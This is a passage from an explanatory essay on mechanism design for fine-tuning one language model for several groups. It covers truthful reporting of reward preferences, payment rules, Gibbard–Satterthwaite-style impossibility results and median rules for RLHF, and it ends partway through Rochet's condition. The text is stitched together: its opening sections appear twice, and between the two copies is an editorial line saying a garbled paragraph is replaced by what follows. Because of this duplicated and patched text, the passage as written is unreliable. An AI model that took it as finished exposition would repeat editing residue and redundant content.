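# When payments can make a training rule truthful: the implementability of rules that aggregate preferences

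## What is a training rule, and what does it mean to implement one?

A training rule is a procedure for turning the reported preferences of several groups of people into one fine-tuned language model. Each group tells the developer what it wants the model to produce. A group that knows the rule may do better by exaggerating than by telling the truth, and the developer then trains on false preferences. One remedy is to charge the groups amounts that depend on what they report. A training rule is implementable if some system of charges makes truthful reporting the best option for every group.

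The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested people with private information will bring it about. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* compares the field to engineering because its practitioners design economic mechanisms much as computer scientists design algorithms. Economists developed the theory largely for auctions and public projects, where the designer has to find out what a painting is worth to each bidder or a bridge to each town. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies this approach to language models. It describes a platform that sells fine-tuning to customers such as the departments of one company or the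 hospitals of one city. These customers share core values but differ in emphasis. A separate model for each would cost too much, so they train one together and share the cost.

The shared model is more like the bridge than the painting, because every group ends up with the same model, instead of one winner taking it home as in an auction. Each group has a reason to steer the model toward its own preferences.

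### Reward models and the formal set-up

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response at random, with some responses more likely than others. After the main training run, developers adjust these probabilities by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge responses, typically by picking the better of two. The developer then uses their judgements to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher numbers to responses people like more. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to increase the average reward of its responses, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Without the penalty, training tends to produce high-scoring text that reads badly, because the reward model only imitates human judgement.

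When there are several groups, each has its own reward model, and the developer has to combine them. Most engineering work on this problem takes the reward models as given, but Sun and colleagues treat them as claims made by groups that have something to gain.

The theory handles each prompt separately, so they fix one prompt and consider a finite set of responses x, which consists of all sequences of tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text) up to some maximum length. A model is a probability distribution π over these responses, and the initial model π₀ gives every response a positive probability. They also assume that the developer can reach any distribution by choosing the network's parameters, which real training only approximates.

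Group i has wᵢ members, who all share one reward vector rᵢ. The vector lists a reward rᵢ(x) for every response. Both rᵢ and wᵢ are private information, and the group can lie about either, for instance by claiming more members than it has. (The sizes are whole numbers, with an upper limit that everyone knows.) A member values a model at the average reward of its responses:

v(π; rᵢ) = Σₓ π(x) rᵢ(x)

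Every member can use the model, so the group as a whole values it at wᵢ times this amount. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and group 1 has a single member, whose reward is 1 for A and 0.4 for B. The group's reward vector is r₁ = (1, 0.4), and the group values a model that produces A and B equally often at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

This valuation is linear in the probabilities, which rules out some preferences. For example, a group can't place extra value on variety, or care more about reducing the chance of a terrible response from one per cent to zero than from two per cent to one.

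### Two ways to normalise rewards

Raw reward scores have no natural scale. Doubling every score does not change a group's ranking of models, so without a convention a group could gain influence over the outcome by reporting larger numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore allow only non-negative reward vectors in which either the highest reward is 1 (maximum normalisation) or the rewards over all responses add up to 1 (summation normalisation). Their results hold under both unless they specify otherwise.

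The two conventions still treat groups differently. A group that finds two of three responses perfect and the third worthless reports (1, 1, 0) under maximum normalisation and (0.5, 0.5, 0) under summation. Summation therefore halves the gap between good and bad responses, which is what moves the trained model. If a group found a thousand responses equally good and the rest worthless, its gap under summation would be a thousandth as large as under maximum normalisation. Summation thus favours groups with narrow tastes, and the effect is quite strong when the set of responses is as large as a language model's.

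Group 1's vector (1, 0.4) follows the maximum convention. Neither convention requires the lowest reward to be zero, so the group can exaggerate by reporting (1, 0), which is also permitted.

### Training rules, payment rules and honesty

A training rule ψ takes the reported reward vectors, the reported sizes and the initial model, and returns a fine-tuned model. Economists call such a function an allocation rule or a social choice function. A payment rule p takes the same inputs and returns the amount that each group must pay. This amount may be zero, or negative if the group receives a subsidy. The developer announces both rules, and the groups then submit their reports, which may be false. Finally, the developer trains the model that ψ prescribes and collects or pays out the amounts given by p.

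The definition doesn't require a training rule to be sensible. A rule can ignore every report and return π₀, or do whatever group 1 asks. More plausible rules choose the model that maximises some objective, such as the total value to all groups or the value to the worst-off group, and break ties by a fixed procedure.

Once the developer has trained a model π and charged group i the amount pᵢ, the group's utility is

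uᵢ = wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − pᵢ

The wᵢ and rᵢ in this formula are the group's true ones, whatever it reported. The report affects the group only through the model it helps to produce and the resulting bill. Economists call this utility quasi-linear because the payment is subtracted from it, so an extra pound lowers the group's utility by the same amount whichever model it gets and however much it has already paid. The formula also assumes that no group runs out of money.

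Subtracting a bill from an average reward makes sense only if both are in the same unit. The model therefore assumes a known exchange rate between reward and money, identical for every member of every group, and sets it to one. I think this is the most questionable assumption in the set-up, because groups rarely have the same ability to pay.

The last paragraph above contains a garbled first-person sentence. The complete section below replaces everything above.

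## What is a training rule, and what does it mean to implement one?

A training rule is a procedure that turns the reported preferences of several groups of people into one fine-tuned language model. Each group tells the developer what it wants the model to produce. A group that knows the rule may do better by exaggerating its preferences than by reporting them truthfully, and the developer then trains on false reports. One remedy is to charge the groups amounts that depend on what they report. A training rule is implementable if some system of charges makes truthful reporting the best choice for every group.

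The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people with private information to bring it about. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares the field to engineering because its practitioners design economic mechanisms much as computer scientists design algorithms. Typical applications are auctions and public projects, where the designer has to find out how much each bidder values a painting or each town values a bridge. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They consider a platform that sells fine-tuning to groups such as the departments of one company or the hospitals of one city.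 These customers share core values but differ in emphasis. Because a separate model for each would cost too much, the customers train one together and share the cost.

The shared model is more like the bridge than the painting, because every group ends up with the same model, rather than one winner taking it home as in an auction. Each group has a reason to push the model toward its own preferences.

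### Reward models and the formal set-up

A language model responds to a prompt at random, with some responses more likely than others. After the main training run, developers adjust these probabilities by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people judge responses, typically by picking the better of two. The developer then fits a reward model to their judgements. This is a function that scores each response, with higher scores for responses that people like more. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher on average, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Without the penalty, training tends to produce poor text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

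When there are several groups, each has its own reward model, and the developer has to combine them. Most engineering work on this problem takes the reward models as given, but Sun and colleagues treat them as claims by groups that have something to gain.

The paper's formal model covers a single prompt, since the theory handles each prompt separately. The set of possible responses x is finite and consists of all sequences of tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text) up to some maximum length. A language model is then a probability distribution π over these responses, and the initial model π₀ gives every response a positive probability. The paper also assumes that the developer can reach any distribution by choosing the network's parameters, which real training only approximates.

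Group i has wᵢ members, who all share one reward vector rᵢ. The vector lists a reward rᵢ(x) for every response. Both rᵢ and wᵢ are private information, and the group can lie about either, for instance by claiming more members than it has. (The sizes are whole numbers, with an upper limit that everyone knows.) A member values a model at the average reward of its responses:

v(π; rᵢ) = Σₓ π(x) rᵢ(x)

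Every member gets to use the model, so the group values it at wᵢ times this amount. Suppose only two responses exist, A and B, and group 1 has a single member, with reward 1 for A and 0.4 for B. The group's reward vector is r₁ = (1, 0.4), and a model that produces A and B equally often is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 to the group.

This valuation is linear in the probabilities, which excludes some preferences. For example, a group can't place extra value on variety, or care more about reducing the chance of a terrible response from one per cent to zero than from two per cent to one.

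### Two ways to normalise rewards

Raw reward scores have no natural scale. Doubling all of a group's scores doesn't change how it ranks models, so without some convention a group could gain influence over the outcome by reporting larger numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore admit only non-negative reward vectors in which either the highest reward is 1 (maximum normalisation) or the rewards over all responses add up to 1 (summation normalisation). Their results hold under both unless they specify otherwise.

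The two conventions still treat groups differently. A group that finds two of three responses perfect and the third worthless reports (1, 1, 0) under maximum normalisation and (0.5, 0.5, 0) under summation normalisation. Summation thus halves the gap between good and bad responses, and this gap is what moves the trained model. If the group found a thousand responses equally good and the rest worthless, the gap would shrink to a thousandth. Summation normalisation therefore favours groups with narrow tastes, and does so strongly when the set of responses is as large as a language model's.

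Group 1's vector (1, 0.4) follows the maximum convention. Neither convention requires the lowest reward to be zero, so the group can exaggerate by reporting (1, 0), which is also permitted.

### Training rules, payment rules and honesty

A training rule ψ takes the reported reward vectors, the reported sizes and the initial model, and returns a fine-tuned model. Economists call such a function an allocation rule or a social choice function. A payment rule p takes the same inputs and returns the amount that each group must pay. This amount can be zero, or negative if the group receives a subsidy. The developer announces both rules, and the groups then submit their reports, which may be false. Finally, the developer trains the model that ψ prescribes and charges each group the amount given by p.

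The definition doesn't require a training rule to be sensible. A rule could ignore every report and return π₀, or do whatever group 1 asks. More plausible rules choose the model that maximises some objective, such as the total value to all groups or the value to the worst-off group, and break ties by a fixed procedure.

Once the developer has trained a model π and charged group i the amount pᵢ, the group's utility is

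uᵢ = wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − pᵢ

The wᵢ and rᵢ in this formula are the group's true values, whatever it reported. Its report affects its utility only by influencing which model is produced and how much the group pays. Economists call this form of utility quasi-linear because the payment is simply subtracted, so each extra pound a group pays lowers its utility by the same amount, whichever model it gets and however much it has already paid. The setup also assumes that no group runs out of money.

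The model subtracts a payment from an average reward, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. It therefore assumes a known exchange rate between reward and money, the same for every member of every group, and sets it to one. This is a strong assumption. A hospital that would pay a large sum to get its best response instead of its worst, and an office that would pay very little, both report a top reward of 1 under maximum normalisation. Only the size wᵢ can distinguish them, and it measures the number of people in each group. If a group's rewards are worth twice as much money to it as the developer assumes, a charge meant to cancel its gain from lying will cancel only half of that gain.

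Honesty now has a precise meaning. Write π and pᵢ for the model and the bill that follow when group i reports truthfully, and π′ and pᵢ′ for those that follow some false report, with the other groups' reports the same in both cases. The pair (ψ, p) is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or DSIC, if

wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − pᵢ ≥ wᵢ v(π′; rᵢ) − pᵢ′

for every group, every true preference and size, every false report, every initial model and every set of reports from the others. A group facing such a mechanism needn't guess what the others will say, or trust them to be honest. The guarantee covers groups that act alone; two groups that coordinate their lies may still profit. It also allows ties, so a false report may do exactly as well as the truth.

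A training rule is implementable if at least one payment rule makes the pair DSIC. Individual rationality is a separate requirement that an honest group never ends with negative utility. Without it, a developer could add a large flat fee to every bill, which would not change the incentive to be honest but would give groups good reason not to participate.

Some rules can't be made truthful by any payments. Suppose a perverse rule for a single group with one member makes the model always produce B if the group reports (1, 0) and always produce A if it reports (0, 1). Let the bills for the two reports be a and b. A group that truly wants A gets −a from honesty and 1 − b from lying, so honesty is its best choice only if b − a ≥ 1. Similarly, honesty is best for a group that truly wants B only if a − b ≥ 1. No pair of bills satisfies both inequalities.

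The failure depends on which preferences are possible. A group's domain is the set of preferences it might have and may report. If the developer knew that the group wanted A, the domain would contain only (1, 0), the group would have no false report to make, and even the perverse rule would be implementable. Each preference added to a domain adds inequalities that the payments must satisfy. In the full model of Sun and colleagues, the domain contains every normalised reward vector paired with every permitted size.

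### Why the same model must carry the same price

It follows directly from DSIC that if two reports t and t′ by group i lead to the same model when the other groups' reports are held fixed, they must have the same price. If t cost more than t′, a group whose true preferences were t could report t′ instead, receive the same model and pay less, which DSIC forbids. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that t′ cannot cost more than t.

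So a truthful payment rule amounts to a price list. Given what the others report, each model that group i could bring about has one price, and the group's report can change what it pays only by changing the model. The mechanism is DSIC exactly when the training rule always gives the group the model it would have picked from the list itself, since a lie can then only get it a model it likes no better at the listed price. Much of the difficulty is in finding prices at which the group's pick matches the training rule's choice for every preference in the domain.

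### Rules that maximise welfare minus a penalty

The rules that Sun and colleagues study most closely carry the structure of ordinary RLHF over to many groups. A social-welfare-maximising rule, or SW-Max rule, picks the model π that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − D(π‖π₀)

The first term adds up the groups' valuations. The second is the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and it takes the form of an f-divergence:

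D(π‖π₀) = Σₓ π₀(x) f(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so a model that stays at π₀ receives no penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, common in RLHF, if f(u) = λu log u; the χ² divergence if f(u) = λ(u − 1)²; and total variation if f(u) = λ|u − 1|. The positive number λ sets the penalty's strength.

For the KL penalty one can write the trained model down explicitly. Let R(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ(x) be the total reported reward of response x, each group counting in proportion to its size. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which means that the marginal benefit of probability is the same number μ for every response:

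R(x) − λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ = μ

Solving for π(x), and absorbing the terms that don't vary with x into a constant, gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/λ)

Training multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its total reward, and the constant of proportionality makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. When λ is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the model hardly changes. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the responses with the highest total reward.

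Adding the same number to the total reward of every response doesn't change the resulting model, under this penalty or any other, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose a group reports two members, each with rewards (1, 0.5). It contributes (2, 1) to the total. If it instead reports one member with rewards (1, 0), it contributes (1, 0), which is lower by 1 for both responses. Both reports lead to the same model, so by the price-list argument, any truthful payment rule must charge the same for two people with a mild preference as for one person with a strong one.

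### A two-group example

Suppose the initial model produces A and B with equal probability, and the developer uses the KL penalty with λ = 1. Group 1 has the rewards r₁ = (1, 0.4) from before. Group 2 cares only about B, with r₂ = (0, 1). Each group has one member.

If both are honest, the totals are 1 for A and 1.4 for B. The trained model produces A with probability e¹/(e¹ + e¹·⁴) = 0.401, and its value to group 1 is 0.401 × 1 + 0.599 × 0.4 = 0.641. (With λ = 10 the probability of A would be 0.490, and with λ = 0.1 only 0.018.)

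Now suppose group 1 claims that B is worthless to it and reports (1, 0). The totals are then 1 and 1, so the model stays at its initial even split. Calculated with the true rewards, group 1's value rises by 0.059 to 0.700, group 2's falls from 0.599 to 0.5, and the developer's objective falls from 1.220 to 1.200. Sun and colleagues compare this kind of manipulation to facility location, where a resident can get a library placed nearer her home by claiming to live further out than she does.

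A group can also gain by inflating its head count, and in this case it gains more that way. If group 1 reports its true rewards but claims three members, the totals become 3 and 2.2, A's probability rises to 0.690, and the model is worth 0.814 to the group's one actual member.

The size of the temptation depends on the penalty. With λ = 1 throughout, the false report (1, 0) has these effects:

| Penalty | Probability of A, honest reports | Probability of A, false report | Group 1's gain |
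|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| χ² divergence | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
| Total variation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Total variation removes the gain here only because it stops training from changing the model. The penalty for moving probability from A to B is 2λ per unit, which exceeds the 0.4 difference between the honest totals, so the model stays where it began whether or not group 1 lies.

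Under the KL penalty, the developer could charge 0.06 more for the report (1, 0) than for the report (1, 0.4). Group 1 would then no longer profit from this particular lie. But the developer can't tell an exaggerating group from one whose rewards really are (1, 0), so both would pay the surcharge. If the surcharge were too high, the truthful group would do better to report a milder preference. The question is which payments, if any, would make telling the truth at least as good as lying for every preference group 1 might have and every report group 2 might make.

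## What happens if no one pays?

Under most SW-Max rules, a group that pays nothing does better by lying, as in the two-group example. Sun and colleagues prove this for the case where every payment is zero and groups lie only about their rewards, not their sizes. They also assume that the trained model gives every response a positive probability, as it always does under the KL penalty.

### Understating the least-liked response

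If a group gives every response the same reward, it values all models equally, so a truthful report is as good as any other. But Sun and colleagues show that if a group has at least two different reward levels and its lowest reward is above zero, some false report leaves it strictly better off than the truth does, whatever the other groups report.

Under maximum normalisation, the group simply lowers the reward of its least-liked response, z, and reports the rest truthfully. The reason lies in the condition that fixes the trained model, with R(x) again the total reported reward and μ the same for every response:

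R(x) − f′(π(x)/π₀(x)) = μ

The lie reduces R(z), which lowers the probability of z. If that probability instead stayed the same or rose, f′ at z would not fall, because f is convex, so μ would have to fall. The other responses have the same R as before, so a lower μ would give each of them a higher f′ and a higher probability. The probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The other responses must gain what z loses, which also requires a lower μ, and a lower μ raises the probability of every one of them. The group has therefore moved probability from the response it likes least to all the others, and its true average reward goes up.

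Under summation normalisation the rewards must still add up to 1, so the group raises its favourite's reward by the amount it lowers z's. The probabilities of the remaining responses then all move in the same direction. The group benefits if they fall, because the lost probability goes to the favourite, and also if they rise, because the added probability comes from z.

This lie requires no knowledge of the other groups, or even any disagreement between groups. Suppose group 1, with rewards (1, 0.4), were the only customer, and the developer used the KL penalty with λ = 1 and an even initial split. The group would get a model worth 0.787 if it reported honestly and 0.839 if it reported (1, 0). The developer weighs the group's reward against the penalty, but the group cares only about the reward, so it exaggerates to offset the penalty.

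Sun and colleagues state the theorem for every SW-Max rule, but it fails for total variation. Their proof uses the derivative f′, which doesn't exist at u = 1 for the total-variation function λ|u − 1|. When λ is large enough, no report can move the model away from π₀. Every response then keeps a positive probability, as the theorem requires, but no one gains by lying. The proof is sound for penalties that are differentiable and strictly convex, such as the KL and χ² penalties.

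### When the lowest reward is already zero

A group whose lowest reward is zero can't lower it further. It may still gain by adjusting a reward in the middle of its range, and a second theorem gives conditions under which it does. Here Sun and colleagues require f to have a continuous second derivative and to be strongly convex, meaning that the second derivative stays above some positive number. The trained model then responds smoothly to small changes in the reports. (The KL penalty qualifies over the range of probabilities that training can reach.) For each response y, they define

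t(y) = Σₓ (rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x)) π₀(x) / f″(π(x)/π₀(x))

where π is the model that results from honesty. The sign of t(y) tells the group what to do: if it is positive, slightly overstating the reward of y raises the group's value, and if it is negative, slightly understating it does.

Under the KL penalty, f″(u) = λ/u, and the formula reduces to

t(y) = (rᵢ(y) − v(π; rᵢ)) / λ

So the group should overstate its reward for a response it likes better than the trained model's average response, and understate its reward for one it likes less. Suppose three responses are equally likely before training, and group 1 has one member with rewards (1, 0.6, 0). The developer again uses the KL penalty with λ = 1. The table gives the model's true value to group 1 for two possible reports by a one-member group 2.

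| Group 2 reports | Group 1 reports (1, 0.6, 0), the truth | Group 1 reports (1, 0, 0) | Group 1 reports (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.676 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.525 | 0.516 | 0.533 |

If group 2 is indifferent, honesty gives group 1 an average of 0.688. The middle response gives it only 0.6, so group 1 gains by understating how much it values that response. If group 2 wants the third response, the average from honesty drops to 0.525, and group 1 gains by overstating the middle response's value instead. A group that guesses wrong about the others does worse than if it had told the truth. Lying is therefore riskier here than with a positive minimum, where the same lie works whatever the other groups want.

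The full theorem, in the paper's appendix, applies only if t(y) is nonzero for some response whose reward is strictly between 0 and 1. The simplified version in the main text omits the condition on the reward. This matters because, under maximum normalisation, a group that gives every response either 0 or 1 has no room to exaggerate, so it does best by reporting its rewards honestly. Group 2 in the earlier two-response example, with rewards (0, 1), is an example. Such a group can still gain by claiming extra members, unless its true size is already at the upper limit.

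Under summation normalisation, a group that values only one response cannot exaggerate either, because its whole reward is already on that response, but a group with several equal favourites can. Suppose a group likes the first two of three responses equally and the third not at all, so its true reward vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0). With the same penalty and initial model, and an indifferent second group, its two favourites get a combined probability of 0.767 if it reports honestly and 0.788 if it reports (1, 0, 0). Because the effect of reward is exponential, the group gains more by putting all its limited reward on one response than by splitting it.

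Apart from these cases, reporting rewards honestly is optimal only by coincidence, for instance when the middle response is worth exactly the model's average. Sun and colleagues also found lies that benefited the liar in simulations with a real language model.

### Pulling a pooled opinion

The same problem arises when people report probabilities instead of rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let each labeler (a person who gives feedback for training) spread a total probability of 1 over the candidate answers to show how much they like each one. The developer pools these opinions and trains on the result. If labeler i gives answer a the probability Pᵢ(a), its pooled probability is proportional to

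(Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α)

The developer chooses the parameter α. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary average. As α goes to minus infinity, the expression approaches the smallest probability that any labeler assigns to the answer, so a single labeler who thinks an answer is unlikely can keep the result low.

Park and colleagues show how easily one labeler can exploit this minimum rule. Suppose there are two answers, and one labeler believes (0.6, 0.4) while all the others believe (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the minima are 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives a pooled opinion of (1/3, 2/3).

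The first labeler wants the pooled opinion to be (0.6, 0.4). The labeler can't raise the minimum for the first answer above 0.2, because of the others' reports, but can lower the minimum for the second answer to any number q below 0.4. Solving 0.2/(0.2 + q) = 0.6 gives q = 2/15, so the labeler reports (13/15, 2/15) and the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4). The number of other labelers makes no difference.

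In this model, a labeler's utility without payments is minus the distance between their true opinion and the pooled one, so the liar already has the highest possible utility. The others can retaliate. If one of them reports (1/30, 29/30), the pooled opinion moves to (0.2, 0.8), which is exactly what they want. The first labeler can respond by lowering q to 1/45, and both sides' reports become more and more extreme. Park and colleagues propose charges to prevent this.

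### Rules that are honest without payments

Some training rules are truthful without payments. If a developer ignores all reports, or always does what group 1 wants, nobody has a reason to lie. Economists call a rule strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy, and the term usually implies that no money changes hands. They have worked out which voting rules are strategyproof, and few of them are attractive.

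The best-known result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently. It concerns rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. If voters may have any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, where one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With only two alternatives, majority voting is also strategyproof, because voting for the alternative you like less can only help it win.

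Two features of a training rule do little to help it avoid this theorem. It returns a probability distribution instead of a single winner, and it can take into account how strongly groups feel as well as how they rank the responses.

In 1977 Gibbard studied rules in which voters still report rankings but the outcome is a lottery over the alternatives. Such a rule is strategyproof only if an honest ranking maximises a voter's expected utility for every set of intensities consistent with that ranking. The theorem also requires unanimity, meaning that an alternative everyone ranks first wins for certain. With three or more alternatives and no restriction on strict rankings, only random dictatorships satisfy both conditions. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that voter's favourite. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences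 under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this result to rules that draw a set of alternatives at random instead of a single one.

Hylland (1980) showed that strategyproofness and unanimity still lead to random dictatorship when voters report the intensity of their preferences as utilities and the rule may use them in any way. If voters can be indifferent between alternatives, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are "weak" random dictatorships, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) summarise in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*. These rules are slightly more general because they pick one of a randomly drawn voter's favourites but may break ties in different ways.

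A developer could implement a random dictatorship by training the model to give each group's favourite response with a fixed probability. (The probabilities can't depend on the sizes groups report, or they would exaggerate.) But the model would never compromise. Suppose two groups of equal size have rewards (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9) for three responses. The third response is worth 0.9 to each group, but random dictatorship chooses the first or second with equal probability, which is worth only 0.5 on average to each.

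These theorems don't directly show that SW-Max rules give groups a reason to lie, because SW-Max rules generally aren't unanimous. Even if every group's favourite is A, the KL penalty keeps some probability on every other response. Without unanimity, more rules are strategyproof, such as always returning π₀ or mixing π₀ with a random dictatorship in fixed proportions, so the direct proofs by Sun and colleagues are needed.

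### How much welfare honesty costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask how much a developer must give up to make labelers honest without paying or charging them. They think payments are often impractical.

In this setup, k labelers each compare n fixed pairs of responses. A known function φ describes each response to a prompt by d numerical features, such as its length or formality. Labeler i has a private vector θᵢ of weights on these features, and their reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. Comparisons are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF and makes the probability of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference in reward. A dishonest labeler picks a false weight vector and answers as a person with those weights would. The developer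 wants the language model that maximises the average reward across labelers, with no penalty for moving away from an initial model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that two existing algorithms are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises total reward while allowing for estimation error. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If both report honestly, a wins by 1 to 3/4, and labeler 1 gets 1/2. If labeler 1 falsely reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike the second feature, a's total drops to 1/2, so b wins and labeler 1 gets 3/4.

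The damage can be much greater. In another example, a single labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and total welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero. The example depends on the liar being allowed to report much larger weights than the other labelers have, and normalising rewards would make that harder.

A strategyproof algorithm avoids this but can lose much of the achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k labelers, such an algorithm loses at least (k − 1)/k in average welfare in the worst case, where the best achievable is about 1. With ten labelers that loss is at least 0.9, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

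The proof turns the learning problem into an election. If each response has its own feature, labelers can rank the responses in any order, so a strategyproof learning algorithm gives a strategyproof voting rule. If the algorithm is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either only two responses can ever win, or one labeler is a dictator whose favourite always wins. In the first case, welfare is very low when everyone wants some other response. For the second case, suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth 1 to everyone else and only slightly less to the dictator. With k labelers, the dictator's choice gives average welfare of 1/k, while the other response would give nearly 1.

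Kleine Buening and colleagues claim the same bound for algorithms that use chance, but that part of the proof has gaps. It relies on Gibbard's theorem for lotteries, which assumes that honesty is best for every set of intensities consistent with a ranking, but their construction gives each ranking only one set of intensities. They also overlook some of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows, such as picking a labeler at random and tossing a coin between that labeler's top two responses. The bound still holds for random dictatorship, which chooses the favourite of a randomly picked labeler. If ten labelers have ten different favourites, each worthless to the other nine, and all ten value a shared second choice at 0.99, random dictatorship yields average welfare of 0.1.

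### Median rules

To do better, the developer has to know something about the labelers' preferences in advance. The classic example is single-peaked preferences. Outcomes lie on a line, and each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Picking the median of the reported ideal points is then strategyproof, a result usually credited to Moulin (1980).

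Suppose three labelers want answers of 50, 100 and 300 words. If the developer uses the average, honest reports give 150 words, and the third labeler can get exactly 300 by asking for 750. If the developer uses the median instead, honest reports give 100 words, and the third labeler can't raise that by asking for more. Asking for fewer than 100 words would only move the median further from what they want. Similarly, the first labeler can't lower the median by asking for less, and the second already gets the length they want.

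Taking the median would also fix the pooling example of Park and colleagues. With two answers, a pooled opinion is a single number, the probability of the first answer, and each labeler wants it as close as possible to their own. If at least two labelers believe 0.2, the median stays at 0.2 no matter what the labeler who believes 0.6 reports.

Sun and colleagues, however, assume that a group's value for a model is linear in the model's response probabilities. With two possible responses, A and B, each group's ideal probability of A is therefore 0 or 1, unless the group is indifferent. The median then amounts to a majority vote between always producing A and always producing B.

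Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features with an algorithm they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons, and construct a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the reported weights.
2. Choose one weight vector from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Collect the results of all possible choices.
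3. Score every policy (a way of responding to prompts) by its average reward under the least favourable of these median vectors.
4. Pick the policy with the highest score.

To avoid the lower bound, the algorithm must assume that the average feature values policies can achieve form a box, so that the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the best policy would set each feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. In effect, labelers would hold a separate majority vote on each feature, and none would gain by voting against their own preference.

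The assumption might be reasonable for features like length and formality. It doesn't hold in Sun and colleagues' set-up, where a group may assign any reward to any response. Each response then needs its own feature, and making one response more likely makes others less likely.

Because real comparisons are noisy, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain no more than a constant times

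κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

from lying. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The factor κᵢ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons are informative about every policy the algorithm might choose. Performance guarantees for this kind of learning usually need good data only about the best policy, but a lie could steer the algorithm towards any policy. The remaining temptation is to exaggerate, so that noise doesn't hide which way a weak preference points.

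Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss of welfare when everyone is honest. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the quality of the data, the bound is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term is meant to capture the difference between the median and the average. The second term grows with the number of labelers, k, so n has to grow faster than k² for it to vanish. The paper concludes that the algorithm approaches the best policy as k and n increase.

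That conclusion doesn't hold in general, because the median of a lopsided distribution doesn't approach the average, however large the sample. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers mildly dislike citations, with a weight of −1, and 40 per cent strongly want them, with a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so maximising welfare means including as many citations as possible. The median weight is −1, so the algorithm includes as few as possible. If the citation feature ranges from −1 to 1, average welfare is −0.6 when it could have been 0.6, and adding labelers or comparisons won't close that gap.

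## When does a payment rule exist?

With payments, a developer can make many more training rules truthful than the dictatorships and medians that work without money. But no payments would make a group honest if the rule always gave it the response it didn't ask for. In *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), Jean-Charles Rochet proved that a rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies cyclic monotonicity, a condition that involves the rule and the groups' possible preferences but no payments. A developer can therefore check whether suitable payments exist before proposing any.

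"Rationalizability" in Rochet's title means implementability. Rochet draws an analogy with revealed preference theory, in which economists know what a consumer bought at which prices and ask whether any preferences could explain the purchases. In Rochet's problem, the designer knows what each possible customer wants and should get, and looks for prices that would lead each customer to choose the intended outcome.

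### How much more one report may cost than another

Take one group, and hold fixed the initial model and what the other groups report. Let t stand for a reward vector r together with a size w. Economists call this the group's type. Let ψ(t) be the model that results if the group reports t. Sun and colleagues define

l(t′, t) = w v(ψ(t); r) − w v(ψ(t′); r)

The quantity l is the value that a group of type t gains, before payments, by reporting t rather than t′. If l is negative, the group would profit from misreporting its type as t′ if there were no payments. In the running example, group 1's true rewards were (1, 0.4), and claiming (1, 0) raised its value by 0.059, so l is −0.059 for that pair.

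With payments, a group of type t has no reason to tell the lie t′ as long as the honest report doesn't cost too much extra:

p(t) − p(t′) ≤ l(t′, t)

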